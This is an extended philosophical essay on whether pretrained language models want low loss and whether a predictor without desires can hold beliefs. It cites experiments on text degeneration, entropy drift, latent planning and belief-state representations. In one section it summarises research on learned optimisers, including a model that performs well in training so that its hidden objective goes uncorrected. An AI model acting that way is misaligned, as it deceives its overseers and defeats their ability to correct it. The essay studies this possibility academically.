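A model might still desire low loss on some other theory. According to the simplest action-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. A trained model is disposed to make predictions with low loss, so it would desire low loss. But the theory also implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this objection as a reason to prefer a more careful version, in which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. For example, Janet wants a yellow mango if she is disposed to go to the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where she thinks she can get one.

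This would require a model to have beliefs about how to achieve low loss. On success semantics, we can't establish that it has any until we know what it wants. Cappelen and Dever avoid this problem by starting with actions and beliefs. They think we can observe that ChatGPT answers questions and believes things, and then infer its desires fairly easily. This won't persuade anyone who doubts that a system can have beliefs before it has desires. It is also less convincing for a base model, which doesn't reliably answer questions.

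Another theory connects desire with pleasure. On this theory, to want something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so, and displeasure in its seeming not to be. If language models can't feel either, they have no desires. Cappelen and Dever give three replies:

- People can want things without taking pleasure in them. Someone may want to run another 50-kilometre race and take no pleasure in the thought of having run it.
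- If desire does require pleasure, perhaps pleasure is only a state that links desire to action. A model could have a state like that without feeling anything.
- If desire requires felt pleasure, and we already have good evidence that the model has desires, we should conclude that it feels pleasure.

I think the example of the runner succeeds, at least against the claim that every desire involves pleasure. We can accept it and still give pleasure an important place. In *Pleasure and Desire*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all decisions, but he distinguishes desires that involve feeling from goal states, and says that many philosophers confuse the two. A model without feelings might then still have goals. The last of the three replies is much weaker here, because it assumes that we already have good evidence of desires, which is what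 we are trying to find for a base model. Answering the objection from pleasure removes a reason to deny that the model wants low loss, but we would still need a reason to think that it does.

A third group of theories, which includes Dretske's, identifies what someone wants with what rewards them, in the sense of driving their learning. We can describe pretraining in these terms by calling the negative of the loss a reward, so that the model receives −1.61 for its prediction about the kettle. But even then, the correction depends on knowing the right answer and doesn't follow from anything the model did.

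Reward may not explain desire even in people. Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, points out that years of buying chocolate at the corner shop can satisfy a desire for chocolate without creating any wish to visit the shop for its own sake. People can work out how to get what they want, so they don't need every success to strengthen the means they used. If this is right, the lack of reinforcement in a model doesn't prove that it wants nothing, though it does remove the main reason for saying that it wants low loss.

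Researchers in reinforcement learning also disagree about this. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count as a dogma the idea that we can think of every goal as maximising a reward signal.

### Butlin on agents and predictors

The difference between reward and correction is central to Butlin's argument that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and those trained by supervised learning are not. In supervised learning, each input comes with a correct output, and training brings the system's outputs closer to the correct ones. Pretraining is very similar, except that nobody has to label the data, because the correct output is the next word in the text.

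Butlin starts from Dretske's theory of action. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. Some state of its visual system occurs when red pellets are in front of it, and learning connects that state to pecking because of this correlation. For Dretske, the state is now the bird's thought that red pellets are there, and the pecking is an action.

An image classifier also meets these conditions, yet it doesn't seem to be an agent or to pursue anything. AlexNet, a network from 2012, learned to sort pictures into a thousand categories. Training connected some of its patterns of activity to the output "panda" because those patterns go with pictures of pandas. Butlin concludes that an agent must learn more than to respond selectively. It must also learn to produce its outputs for their instrumental value, which is how far they help it do well over a series of interactions.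 DQN, for example, opens the door because of the gem behind it. But AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training could not take account of such effects if there were any.

The same argument applies to a base model. In training, its predictions don't affect the text that follows, so it can't learn to make one prediction for the sake of a later one. A post on the forum LessWrong, *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, similarly finds no apparent incentive for a predictor to take steps that would make its later predictions more likely to be correct.

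Most language models can use information from earlier words when they predict later ones, and the corrections for later words also change how the model processes earlier ones. A model can therefore learn to store information when it reads "kettle" that will be useful several words later, so in some sense it is preparing for later predictions. But Butlin requires a model to learn to choose outputs because of the inputs they will bring, and it still doesn't learn to do that.

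On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent depends on its history. A copy trained by supervised learning to do exactly what DQN does would not be an agent, because its training took no account of the consequences of what it did. DQN remains an agent after its weights are fixed, because it still does what it learned to do for the sake of reward.

That makes the argument hard to combine with success semantics. The desire rule concerns what a state tends to cause now, so if DQN and its copy have the same internal states, with the same effects, they have the same desires under the rule. On Whyte's account, Swampman can also have desires at once, whereas Butlin thinks that a being with no history of learning is not yet an agent. Someone who accepts success semantics can agree that prediction training gives a model no practice at pursuing low loss. But to conclude that the model has no desires,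 they have to look at what its internal states do as well as how it was trained.

Being an agent in this sense may not be enough for desire anyway. Butlin says that the account of goals isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), Butlin distinguishes minimal agency from a more demanding kind, which is possible for systems that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead. A forthcoming chapter, *Desire in AI*, considers arguments for and against attributing desires to various systems. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, a website that lists philosophers' work, many AI systems arguably pursue goals such as winning games or helping users, and forms of learning similar to those used in AI are associated with desire in people and animals. The chapter also suggests that cases from AI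 can help philosophers test proposed conditions for desire. Base models seem useful for this. If a condition implies that AlexNet wants to classify pandas merely because training corrected its mistakes, it is probably too weak.

### Low loss as a function

Low loss could be the model's function even if the model doesn't want it. A heart's function is to pump blood, and it can do this well or badly, but it doesn't want to pump. On the usual account of function in biology, the heart has this function because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood.

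Animals do have desires, but these can be very different from what evolution selected for. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal to pass on its genes, but the animal itself may want only food. Papineau makes the same point about people, whose desires are mostly for short-term things like warmth, sex and chocolate ice cream. When our ancestors were evolving, getting these things went together well enough with having offspring. People keep eating chocolate even when they know it is making them fat and does nothing for their reproductive success, which shows that they want the chocolate itself. Papineau can imagine much more intelligent beings whose only desire is to pass on their genes, and who work out every action from that, but he thinks living like this would probably have overtaxed our cognitive capacities.

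Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that training is enough like natural selection to create functions. Weights that reduce prediction error tend to survive training, as traits that improve fitness tend to survive in a population, so the function of an arrangement of weights depends on how it helped to lower the loss. They acknowledge that genetic mutations are random while gradient descent moves the weights directly towards lower loss, but they don't think this difference matters. I agree, since a method of improvement doesn't need random variation to give its products a function.

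It may matter more that training usually involves a single network, with no population of rivals. Butlin, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, still accepts that learning from feedback creates functions, because, like natural selection, it preserves things for their effects and can build up complicated abilities. But not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function.

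Goldstein and Levinstein also say that an optimisation process "creates a clear sense of a goal". This seems to go too far if it means a goal that the model has. Their argument shows that the model's parts can work well or badly by some standard, and the same is true of a heart.

Still, a function can help give a model's states content, as it does for a toad. Toads have a visual state that becomes active in response to small, dark, moving objects. On Karen Neander's account, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, the state represents such objects because natural selection favoured toads whose visual systems responded to them, since those toads caught more flies. The account gives the state content without mentioning anything the toad wants. It also allows for mistakes, such as a quirk of the visual system activating the state when nothing is there.

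A language model's internal states could get content in the same way. One example is the state that helps a model write "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". If training preserved the state because it responds to plural subjects, responding to them is its function. When it becomes active after a singular subject, it misrepresents that subject, whether or not the model wants its verbs to agree.

Neander's account differs from success semantics because the agent's desires play no part in it. Using it to attribute representations to a base model therefore doesn't show that the model has the desires success semantics requires.

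Papineau uses biological functions in a way that stays closer to success semantics. On his view, a desire is for the result it has the biological function of producing. A belief has the function of helping to satisfy whatever desires it combines with, and its truth condition is the condition under which it would do so. This explains what fixes the content of desires, but only in a system that already has states that work as desires.

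Papineau makes the purpose of beliefs depend on desires because a belief can serve a biological purpose even when it is false. Suppose that natural selection makes soldiers believe they won't be injured, even when they probably will be, so that they don't flinch in battle. If that purpose directly determined the belief's content, the belief would count as true of many soldiers who are about to be hurt. Papineau avoids this result by appealing to what the soldier wants. A coward who cares most about staying unhurt, and goes into battle because of this belief, gets what he wants only if the belief is true.

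A similar problem could arise for a language model. Its training text often repeats the saying that lightning never strikes twice in the same place. A state that leads the model to complete the saying lowers the loss, although the saying is false. If lowering the loss is all that determines the state's function, the state may represent only what people tend to write, and it is harder to show that it represents anything about lightning. The plural state doesn't have this problem, because it is about the text.

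### The agent that ran past the coin

What training selects for and what a system pursues can also differ in machines that are much better candidates for having goals than a base model is. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published experiments with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent with reinforcement learning and rewarded it only for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level.

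The researchers then put the coin somewhere else. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When they moved the coin in a small share of the training levels as well, the agent ignored it less often.

The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin. But in training, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level always happened together, so the reward did not distinguish between them. The agent may have wanted to reach the end, or to keep moving right, or it may have had only a set of habits for dealing with what was on the screen. We cannot tell which from its training record. The researchers learned something about what it was pursuing only when they separated the coin from the end of the level.

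Low loss also goes together with many other things in training. A model that predicts text well continues a proof as a mathematician would, makes verbs agree with their subjects, and gives the usual capital for each country. If the model pursues anything at all, it might pursue one of these instead. The training program calculates the loss and not these other things, but that gives no special reason to think that the model pursues low loss.

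### Could a model come to want low loss?

None of this rules out a desire for low loss. Natural selection could in principle produce an animal that wanted to pass on its genes, and training might produce a model that wanted to predict well.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues discussed a possibility of this kind in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Gradient descent is an optimiser, since it searches for weights that give a low loss, and they pointed out that the network it finds could be an optimiser too. Such a network would represent an objective internally and search through possible outputs or plans for those that best achieved it. Its objective might be the training program's, or something else that led to good results in training. They also described a system that has some other objective but understands that it is in training, and might perform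 well so that training would not change that objective. A language model like this would want low loss only as a means, much as Prema may want to go to the market only for the cherries.

A model with such an objective would have the kind of desire that success semantics needs, which the base model has so far lacked. The desire would be an internal state that represented low loss and combined with the model's representations of its situation to determine what it did. It would count as a desire regardless of what had produced it.

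Some evidence shows that language models can look ahead. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model, as it wrote poetry. They found that features for possible rhyming words were active before the model wrote the line that led to them, so it seems to have chosen words to reach a rhyme. But this doesn't show that the model was aiming for low loss, and it had received post-training. Butlin accepts that a base model might learn to consider which words could follow the next one, but doesn't count this as agency if the model does it only to predict the next word better.

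There is also a reason to doubt that training on prediction would favour a desire for low loss. Suppose that after some opening words, the next word is "stove" in a proportion q of cases and something else in the rest. If the model gives "stove" a probability of p, its average loss is:

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The expected loss is lowest when p equals q. If "stove" comes next 30% of the time, the model does best by giving it a probability of exactly 0.3. A model that wanted low loss would therefore output the same probabilities as an equally well-informed model that wanted nothing, and the training program would correct both in the same way. Wanting low loss would bring no advantage unless it helped the model become better informed, and it would take up part of the network that could otherwise store information useful for prediction. The two models could behave differently once their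 outputs affected the text they had to predict next, which happens whenever a base model generates text.

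## A base model continuing its own text: does it try to keep loss low?

When a base model generates text, its own output becomes its input. A model that wanted low loss could then steer the text towards words that are easy to predict. It can't do this in training because the text is fixed. So we can look for this desire in how a model continues its own text.

### A choice between two words

Suppose that after a certain opening, the training text continues with word A 30% of the time and word B 70%. A is always followed by the same ten words, as in a well-known prayer. B is followed by ten words that are much harder to guess, because each has four equally likely options.

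Loss is easiest to measure in bits here, using logarithms to base 2. The loss on a word is 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and 2 bits if the model gave it 1/4. The total loss is therefore 20 bits on the ten words after B and zero on the ten after A.

A model that copies the statistics gives A a probability of 0.3. If the program picks words according to the model's probabilities, A comes up 30% of the time, and the loss on the later words averages 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 20 = 14 bits. A model that wanted low loss, and could tell where each word led, would make A almost certain. If it gave A a probability of 0.99, the loss on the later words would average only 0.2 bits.

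Adding the cost of the first word gives these totals:

| | Probability of A | Average loss on training text | Average loss on its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the statistics | 0.30 | 14.9 bits | 14.9 bits |
| Favours the easy passage | 0.99 | 18.7 bits | 0.3 bits |

Ordinary pretraining rewards only the first model. In the training text, B follows 70% of the time whatever the model predicts, so the loss on the later words is still 14 bits. By favouring A, the second model only raises the loss on the first word, from 0.9 bits to 4.7. Training would keep correcting it until it gave A a probability of 0.3.

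The same holds for whole documents. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that, for a fixed distribution of texts, a model's average loss on a document is the sum of how unpredictable the texts are and how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The model can't change the texts, so it can lower its loss only by matching their statistics more closely. The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this kind of training "consequence-blind".

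### Why generated text gets stuck in loops

Base models do sometimes produce extremely predictable text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had a version of GPT-2 with 762 million weights continue the openings of 5,000 web pages, using various rules for picking words. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times. (They reported perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits.)

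| How the program picked words | Perplexity | Bits per token | Repetitive continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest word | 1.50 | 0.6 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 0.6 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the model's probabilities | 22.73 | 4.5 | 0.22% |
| Human text, for comparison | 12.38 | 3.6 | 0.28% |

The weights were the same in every case, so the differences between the machine-written texts come from the selection rule. Always picking the most likely word isn't even a good way to get low loss. In the A/B example, this rule selects B and then incurs a loss of 20 bits.

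Beam search does better because it keeps several candidate continuations and returns one with a high total probability. It would pick A, since A and its passage together have a probability of 0.3, while any one continuation of B has a probability below one in a million. We would expect the same result from something that wanted low loss. But the search program, not the model, compares the continuations, and the model would supply the same probabilities to any other program.

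But the selection rule explains only part of the repetition. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase is repeated, the model gives a higher probability to repeating it again. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) reports a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and repetition in the output. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which summarizes this research, also concludes that the selection rule is not the only cause.

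None of this requires a desire for low loss. When a real text has repeated the same line three times, it may well be a song or a list, so a fourth repetition is a reasonable prediction. A model that is merely good at prediction can therefore get stuck in a loop if the program always picks the most likely word. A model that wanted low loss would have a reason to start loops even under ordinary sampling, but GPT-2 produced them slightly less often than people did when its text was sampled that way.

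### Does a model's own text become easier to predict?

If base models steered towards predictable text, their uncertainty should fall as they write. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this uncertainty in base models with about half a billion to 70 billion weights. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. At each step the researchers recorded the entropy of the model's probabilities, which equals its expected loss on the next token if those probabilities are right. They compared this entropy with the model's actual loss on the human continuation.

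The models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of their own text was higher than that loss and kept rising. Larger models did only slightly better on articles and stories but improved more on code. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had reported a similar drift in GPT-2.

The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. Sampling occasionally picks a rare word, the model has seen few texts that continue from there, and its next predictions are less certain. This doesn't prove that the models had no desire for low loss, since a desire can go unsatisfied. But a model that wanted low loss, and could tell which words would make its later predictions less certain, should have avoided some of them.

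Cao and colleagues also describe a rule that would do this. It adjusts the probability of each candidate word according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be if the program picked it:

adjusted weight = p^(1 + α) × 2^(−α × expected later bits)

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment. In the A/B example, if α is 0.1, the weights are about 0.27 for A and 0.17 for B, so the probability of A rises from 30% to 61%. If α is 1, A becomes almost certain.

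A small preference for A would be weak evidence of a desire, since an imperfect model might lean slightly towards predictable continuations simply because this makes it a better predictor. The lean could help because words that lead to great uncertainty may often be ones that a human writer would not have used. Cao and colleagues prove that, given accurate estimates of later uncertainty, they can choose α so that the adjustment makes a model's own text less uncertain without increasing its loss on human text. A preference strong enough to worsen the model's predictions of human text would be much better evidence of a desire.

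*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. It measured the entropy of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-weight model, at four stages of its development as the model read its own text and text by other models. If the base model had been steering towards predictable text, its own text should have been easier for it to predict. But its entropy was essentially the same on both. A difference appeared only during post-training, and grew as it went on.

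They also had the base version of Llama 3.1 70B continue 20 passages of web text. Its entropy stayed roughly level with ordinary sampling, fell when the program favoured likelier words, and rose when the program gave unlikely words more of a chance. Cao and colleagues found a rise under ordinary sampling, perhaps because their samples were different, but entropy did not fall under ordinary sampling in either study.

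No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to give a base model the A/B choice itself. Researchers could test this by putting a hundred sample passages in the prompt, thirty beginning with A and seventy with B, and measuring how often the model continues with A. A second prompt, in which both words lead to equally predictable passages, would show how closely the model copies the frequencies when neither choice leads to lower loss. The weights would stay fixed throughout, so training could not correct a preference for A.

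Two forum posts discuss difficulties with tests of this kind. *steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* recommends starting each option with a neutral word such as "heads" or "tails". Otherwise, a model might avoid an option only because its first word is rare. *testing for consequence blindness in llms using the hi ads* notes that a model might show foresight because it is imitating a person who has it. A reply to that post suggests that using an invented language would make imitation less likely.

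### Planning a sentence

Language models can look ahead without wanting low loss. Training on fixed text encourages looking ahead, because anticipating where a sentence is going makes the writer's next word easier to predict.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways a model's work on one word might help with later ones. In "pre-caching", the model calculates something that is useful only later. With "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the next word happens to help with later words too.

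To tell these apart, they trained some models so that errors on later words could not change how the model processed earlier ones. These models could learn to leave breadcrumbs but not to pre-cache. The researchers compared them with ordinary models on two kinds of task:

- **An artificial number task.** The right answer sometimes depended on a calculation involving each of the previous ten numbers. Ordinary models learned to do part of the calculation as each number arrived, and had very low error. The restricted models did much worse, and in some versions hardly better than always answering zero.
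- **Real text.** An ordinary GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 (using natural logarithms) and a restricted one had 3.40. A model that could use only the current word had a loss of 5.33.

Breadcrumbs therefore explain most of what a small model gains from earlier words in real text. In another experiment, with models of up to 2.8 billion weights, pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

In pre-caching, a model computes information that it will use to predict later tokens, much as a pianist who is sight-reading looks a few bars ahead. This helps the model predict whatever text comes, but doesn't show that it wants text that is easier to predict.

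Hanna and Ameisen looked for a stronger kind of planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). By their definition, a model plans to use a word if it has an internal representation that causes it to produce that word later and to produce earlier words that fit it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an", not "a".

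They tested models from the Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights. The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Inside the largest model, representations of "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. When the researchers switched such representations off, "an" became less likely. In cases where a model had wrongly preferred "a", making the representations five times as strong made "an" more likely.

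The models planned less when they wrote rhyming couplets. When the researchers changed the representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models seem to have represented the rhyme in advance without adjusting the earlier words to fit it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that the location of such planning information within a model also varies with the model's size and design.

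The Qwen-3 models in the main experiments had received post-training, so the results aren't direct evidence about base models. But prediction alone could produce the same behaviour. Whether a writer's next word is "a" or "an" depends on the noun the writer is about to use, so an accurate predictor has to anticipate the noun.

This makes it hard to say whether the "accountant" state is a desire to write "accountant" or a belief that "accountant" is coming, because either would lead the model to write "an". The umbrella example has the same problem.

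Even if the state is a desire, it is a desire for a particular word. To show that the model wanted low loss, researchers would have to find that it chose the noun because that choice made the rest of the text easier to predict. Evidence of planning alone wouldn't show this, since people often plan sentences to surprise someone.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason why planning is limited. If a model fails to predict "an" in training, the text supplies "an" anyway, so the model can still predict "accountant" without having to continue from the wrong article. Models that learn from text they have written themselves may be under more pressure to plan.

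### When training does reward changing the input

Pretraining doesn't reward a model for making its later input easier to predict, but other kinds of training can. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built a very simple prediction problem in which making a worse prediction now reduces the loss later.

At each step, the system predicts two random numbers, each zero on average. Its loss is the square of each error, so predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss at that step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the control number, the other number becomes exactly zero at the next step, which makes it easy to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss on the control number. If the other number's variation would normally add more than 0.25 to the expected loss, the system gets a lower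 total loss by making the worse prediction for the control number.

Systems trained by ordinary gradient descent did not learn to do this. They kept predicting numbers close to zero, even though their predictions affected what came next. Each correction reduced the error on the current numbers, regardless of the effect on later ones.

The result often changed when the researchers added population-based training. In this method, several systems learn in parallel, and the training program regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. A system that happened to predict above 0.5 had easier numbers to predict, so it scored well and the program copied it. The effect was stronger in larger populations and when the program replaced systems more often.

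Moving the systems between copies of the problem, so that when one system made the numbers easier to predict, another got the benefit, reduced the effect. This worked well in the simple problem but not in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training produced more accurate predictions of users' clicks but also made users' interests change faster.

A base model could therefore acquire a habit of steering towards easy text if its developers kept whichever models had the lowest loss on their own output. Selecting models by their loss on human text would not produce this habit, because steering would not help with text that is already written. Even in the first case, the habit would not have to involve a desire, because a system can learn to predict 0.6 without representing how its prediction affects the next number.

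### The dark room

Some theories of mind imply that all agents try to reduce prediction error. According to active inference, a theory from neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and can make its predictions more accurate either by revising them or by acting to make them come true. If I expect to see my hand on the cup but my hand is still on the table, I can correct my expectation or reach for the cup.

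A well-known objection is that such a mind would look for a dark, quiet room and stay in it, since nothing surprising would happen there. People and animals don't do this. For a language model, the easy passage after A is equivalent to the dark room, and so is a loop that repeats one sentence forever.

Defenders reply that a living thing's predictions depend partly on a requirement that its future sensations be typical of the state in which it normally lives, as *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) explains. For an animal that expects to eat on 99 days out of 100, a day without food carries 6.6 bits of surprise, even in a dark, quiet room. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes such agents as encoding both their preferences and their beliefs as probability distributions.

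The reply treats what an agent wants as part of what it predicts. This explains why animals leave dark rooms, but it makes the theory less useful for finding out whether a predictor has desires, because we would first have to know which of its predictions it acts to fulfil and which are only forecasts.

One could likewise claim that a base model wants its text to resemble human writing, not merely to be easy to predict. Such a model should pick A 30% of the time, so it would behave the same in the A/B test as a model that wants nothing. But when sampling picks a strange word, a model that wanted human-like text should try to return to it, whereas Cao and colleagues found that base models drift further away. The models may only be bad at recovering, but the drift doesn't support the claim that they want to.

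*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares language models with active inference agents. Both learn a model of their input by reducing prediction error. Language models also act, in that people read their output, follow their advice and publish their text. The main difference, on this account, is that language models mostly don't perceive the effects of what they do. An animal sees the results of its movements at once, but a language model's output may reach a later model's training text a year or more afterwards, if at all.

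Kulveit and colleagues expected this gap to narrow as developers trained new models on web pages written by older ones, on conversations with users, or continuously while people used them. They predicted that models in a tighter loop would learn to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody intended to make them more like agents.

The experiment with the two numbers is a reason to doubt that a tighter loop would be enough. The system's predictions affected its very next input, and gradient descent still did not train it to use this. The same may be true of a language model trained on web pages that earlier models wrote. If those pages contain A 30% of the time, training will still push the new model towards giving A a probability of 0.3.

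## A predictor with no desires: can it still have beliefs?

Neither a base model's training nor the text it generates gives much reason to think that it wants low loss, and perhaps it wants nothing. We can more easily see whether it could still have beliefs by considering a much smaller model, trained on a source so simple that we can calculate exactly what a perfect predictor would keep track of.

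### A source with three hidden states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the output of artificial sources. One source, called Mess3, produces a string of the letters A, B and C. It has three hidden states, one for each letter. At each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then prints the letter for the state it is now in with probability 0.85, or either of the other letters with probability 0.075 each.

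Someone reading the string never sees the states but can work out how likely each one is. Imagine an observer who knows all the rules. After each letter, the observer updates the probability of each state j as follows:

new P(j) = (sum over all states i of P(i) × P(moving from i to j and printing that letter)) / P(that letter)

The denominator is the probability the observer gave that letter in advance, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the three states are equally likely at the start, the observer's probabilities change like this:

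| Letters so far | A state | B state | C state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The order of the letters matters because the source may have changed state in between, so the latest letter is the best guide.

Predicting this source is harder than running it. The source has only three states, but the observer's probabilities for those states can take infinitely many values. Simplex (2025), Shai's research group, explains that tracking these probabilities generally takes a much more complicated structure than the one that produced the data. We can plot each set of three probabilities as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The points for all possible strings form a fractal, a shape that contains smaller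 and smaller copies of itself.

### Finding the observer's probabilities in the network

The network that Shai and colleagues trained on Mess3 had four layers and could read ten letters at a time. At each letter, each layer output 64 numbers, called activations. Training corrected only the network's predictions of the next letter, and the training data did not include Mess3's hidden states.

The researchers then gave the network every possible string and recorded the activations in its last layer. They used linear regression to fit three weighted sums of the 64 activations to the observer's three probabilities, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. When they plotted these sums in the triangle, the fractal appeared.

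Regression on 64 numbers might seem able to produce almost any shape, so they checked the result. When they fitted the weights on a fifth of the data, the fractal still appeared in the rest. When they paired each string with the probabilities for a different string, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it did not simply come from the network's design.

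The weakness of Mess3 as a test is that the probabilities of the hidden states and the probabilities of the next letter determine each other. For example, the more likely the A state is, the more likely the next letter is to be A. A network that stored only its next prediction would therefore carry the same information about the hidden states as one that stored their probabilities.

With some sources, two observers can make the same prediction about the next digit but different predictions about the one after. Suppose a source repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1. An observer who knows this pattern, joins at an unknown point and reads "01" knows that the next digit is the random one and that a 0 will follow it. An observer who instead reads "10" also gives the next digit even odds, but expects the digit after it to be a 1 with a probability of three quarters.

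Shai and colleagues trained a network on a source with many cases of this kind. It prints two random digits, then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and starts again. An ideal observer of this source can be in 36 different conditions, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. For each pair of conditions, the researchers compared the distance between the network's activations with the distance between the observer's probabilities. The two matched closely, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. The R² was only 0.31 when they used the distances between next-digit predictions instead, which suggests that the network was keeping distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction.

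The network needs these distinctions because later predictions may depend on them. They were missing from the last layer, which only has to produce the next prediction, but the researchers recovered them by combining the activations from all the layers.

These results show that the network carries the observer's probabilities, but the researchers did not test whether it arrives at them by anything like the observer's rule. They also mention a hand-designed transformer that predicts the same source perfectly without representing the probabilities in this linear form. Their sources had at most five hidden states. Ordinary language would have far more states than a language model has activations, so the model could at best keep a compressed version of the probabilities.

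### A technical sense of "belief"

Shai and colleagues call the observer's probabilities "belief states". In the theory they use, a belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states of a source, given its output so far. The definition doesn't involve desire or action. A phone that estimates its position from weak satellite signals may have belief states in this sense, but we wouldn't conclude from the term alone that the phone believes anything about where it is.

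So we still have to ask whether any of the network's states is a belief. The best candidate is the AA pattern, the pattern of activations that occurs after the letters A, A, when the observer is almost certain that the source is in the A state. It seems natural to say that the network then believes it is.

If the belief rule requires at least one actual desire, the AA pattern is not a belief about anything. Suppose instead that a belief that P requires only that every desire the pattern combines with would lead to success if P. When there are no desires, this is automatically true for any P, just as it is automatically true that everyone in an empty room speaks Finnish. The pattern would then be a belief that the source is in the A state, that it is in the B state, and that Oslo is in Peru. Because the rule would fit every content equally well, it would not determine what the pattern is a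 belief about.

Defining a successful action as one that brings about what the agent judges to be good, rather than what it desires, raises two problems. The theory would need to explain the content of those judgments, and there is no sign that the network makes any. The definition draws on a view reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: some philosophers think that judging something to be good can move a person to act even if they have no desire for it.

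### Adding desires in imagination

A defender of the theory can reply that belief is a disposition, so a state can be a belief because of how it would guide action if the system had desires. Salt in a jar is likewise soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Stalnaker's definition, as Goldstein and Levinstein quote it, makes belief a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires, "whatever they are".

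Something like this must be right about people. Someone with severe depression may for a time want nothing, but they still believe that their sister lives in Leeds. If the wish to see her came back, they would take a train to Leeds.

We can try the same thing with the network. Suppose engineers attach a device with three buttons, one for each hidden state of the source. The device has whatever it takes to want a prize, and it gets one if it presses the button for the source's current state. After the letters A, A, it reads the network's activations and presses the A button. This wins the prize if the source is in the A state, so by the belief rule the AA pattern is a belief that the source is in that state.

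However, the engineers chose how to connect the device to the activations, and they could have made it press the B button in response to the AA pattern. Pressing B succeeds if the source is in the B state, so the same pattern would then be the belief that it is in the B state. That device would usually lose, but so would anyone with false beliefs. We can't object that it misreads the pattern without assuming that the pattern already means something. The depressed person doesn't raise this problem, because their brain already has a way of combining a wish to see someone with a belief about where that person lives.

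The engineers could let the device learn its own connections by trial and error. It would probably learn to press A after the AA pattern, because that wins most often. It wins most often because the pattern correlates with the A state, as it already did before anyone attached the device. The pattern's content would then come from the information it carries, much as in function-based theories, and the added desire would explain little of that content.

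It also matters which desire the engineers add. If the device got its prize for guessing the next letter, it would press the same button after the AA pattern but succeed if the next letter were A. No single condition guarantees success in both games. If truth only has to make success likelier, as Nanay proposes, the A state is a better candidate for the truth condition. It guarantees success in the first game, and in the second it gives the next letter about a 77% chance of being A, compared with 11% for either of the other states. So if we allow a range of added desires and give up the guarantee, it starts to look reasonable to interpret the device as having a belief about the hidden state. But this still assumes that the engineers have connected the device in the right way.

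### Creating a belief or revealing one

Whether the device reveals a belief or helps to create one depends on what may count as a trigger for a disposition. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, reports the philosopher Galen Strawson's proposal that the conditions that trigger a thing's dispositions cannot include turning it into an agent. Milligan, for example, is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A heap of the same chemicals as Milligan's body would also applaud if something organised it into a person like Milligan, but the heap has no such disposition now.

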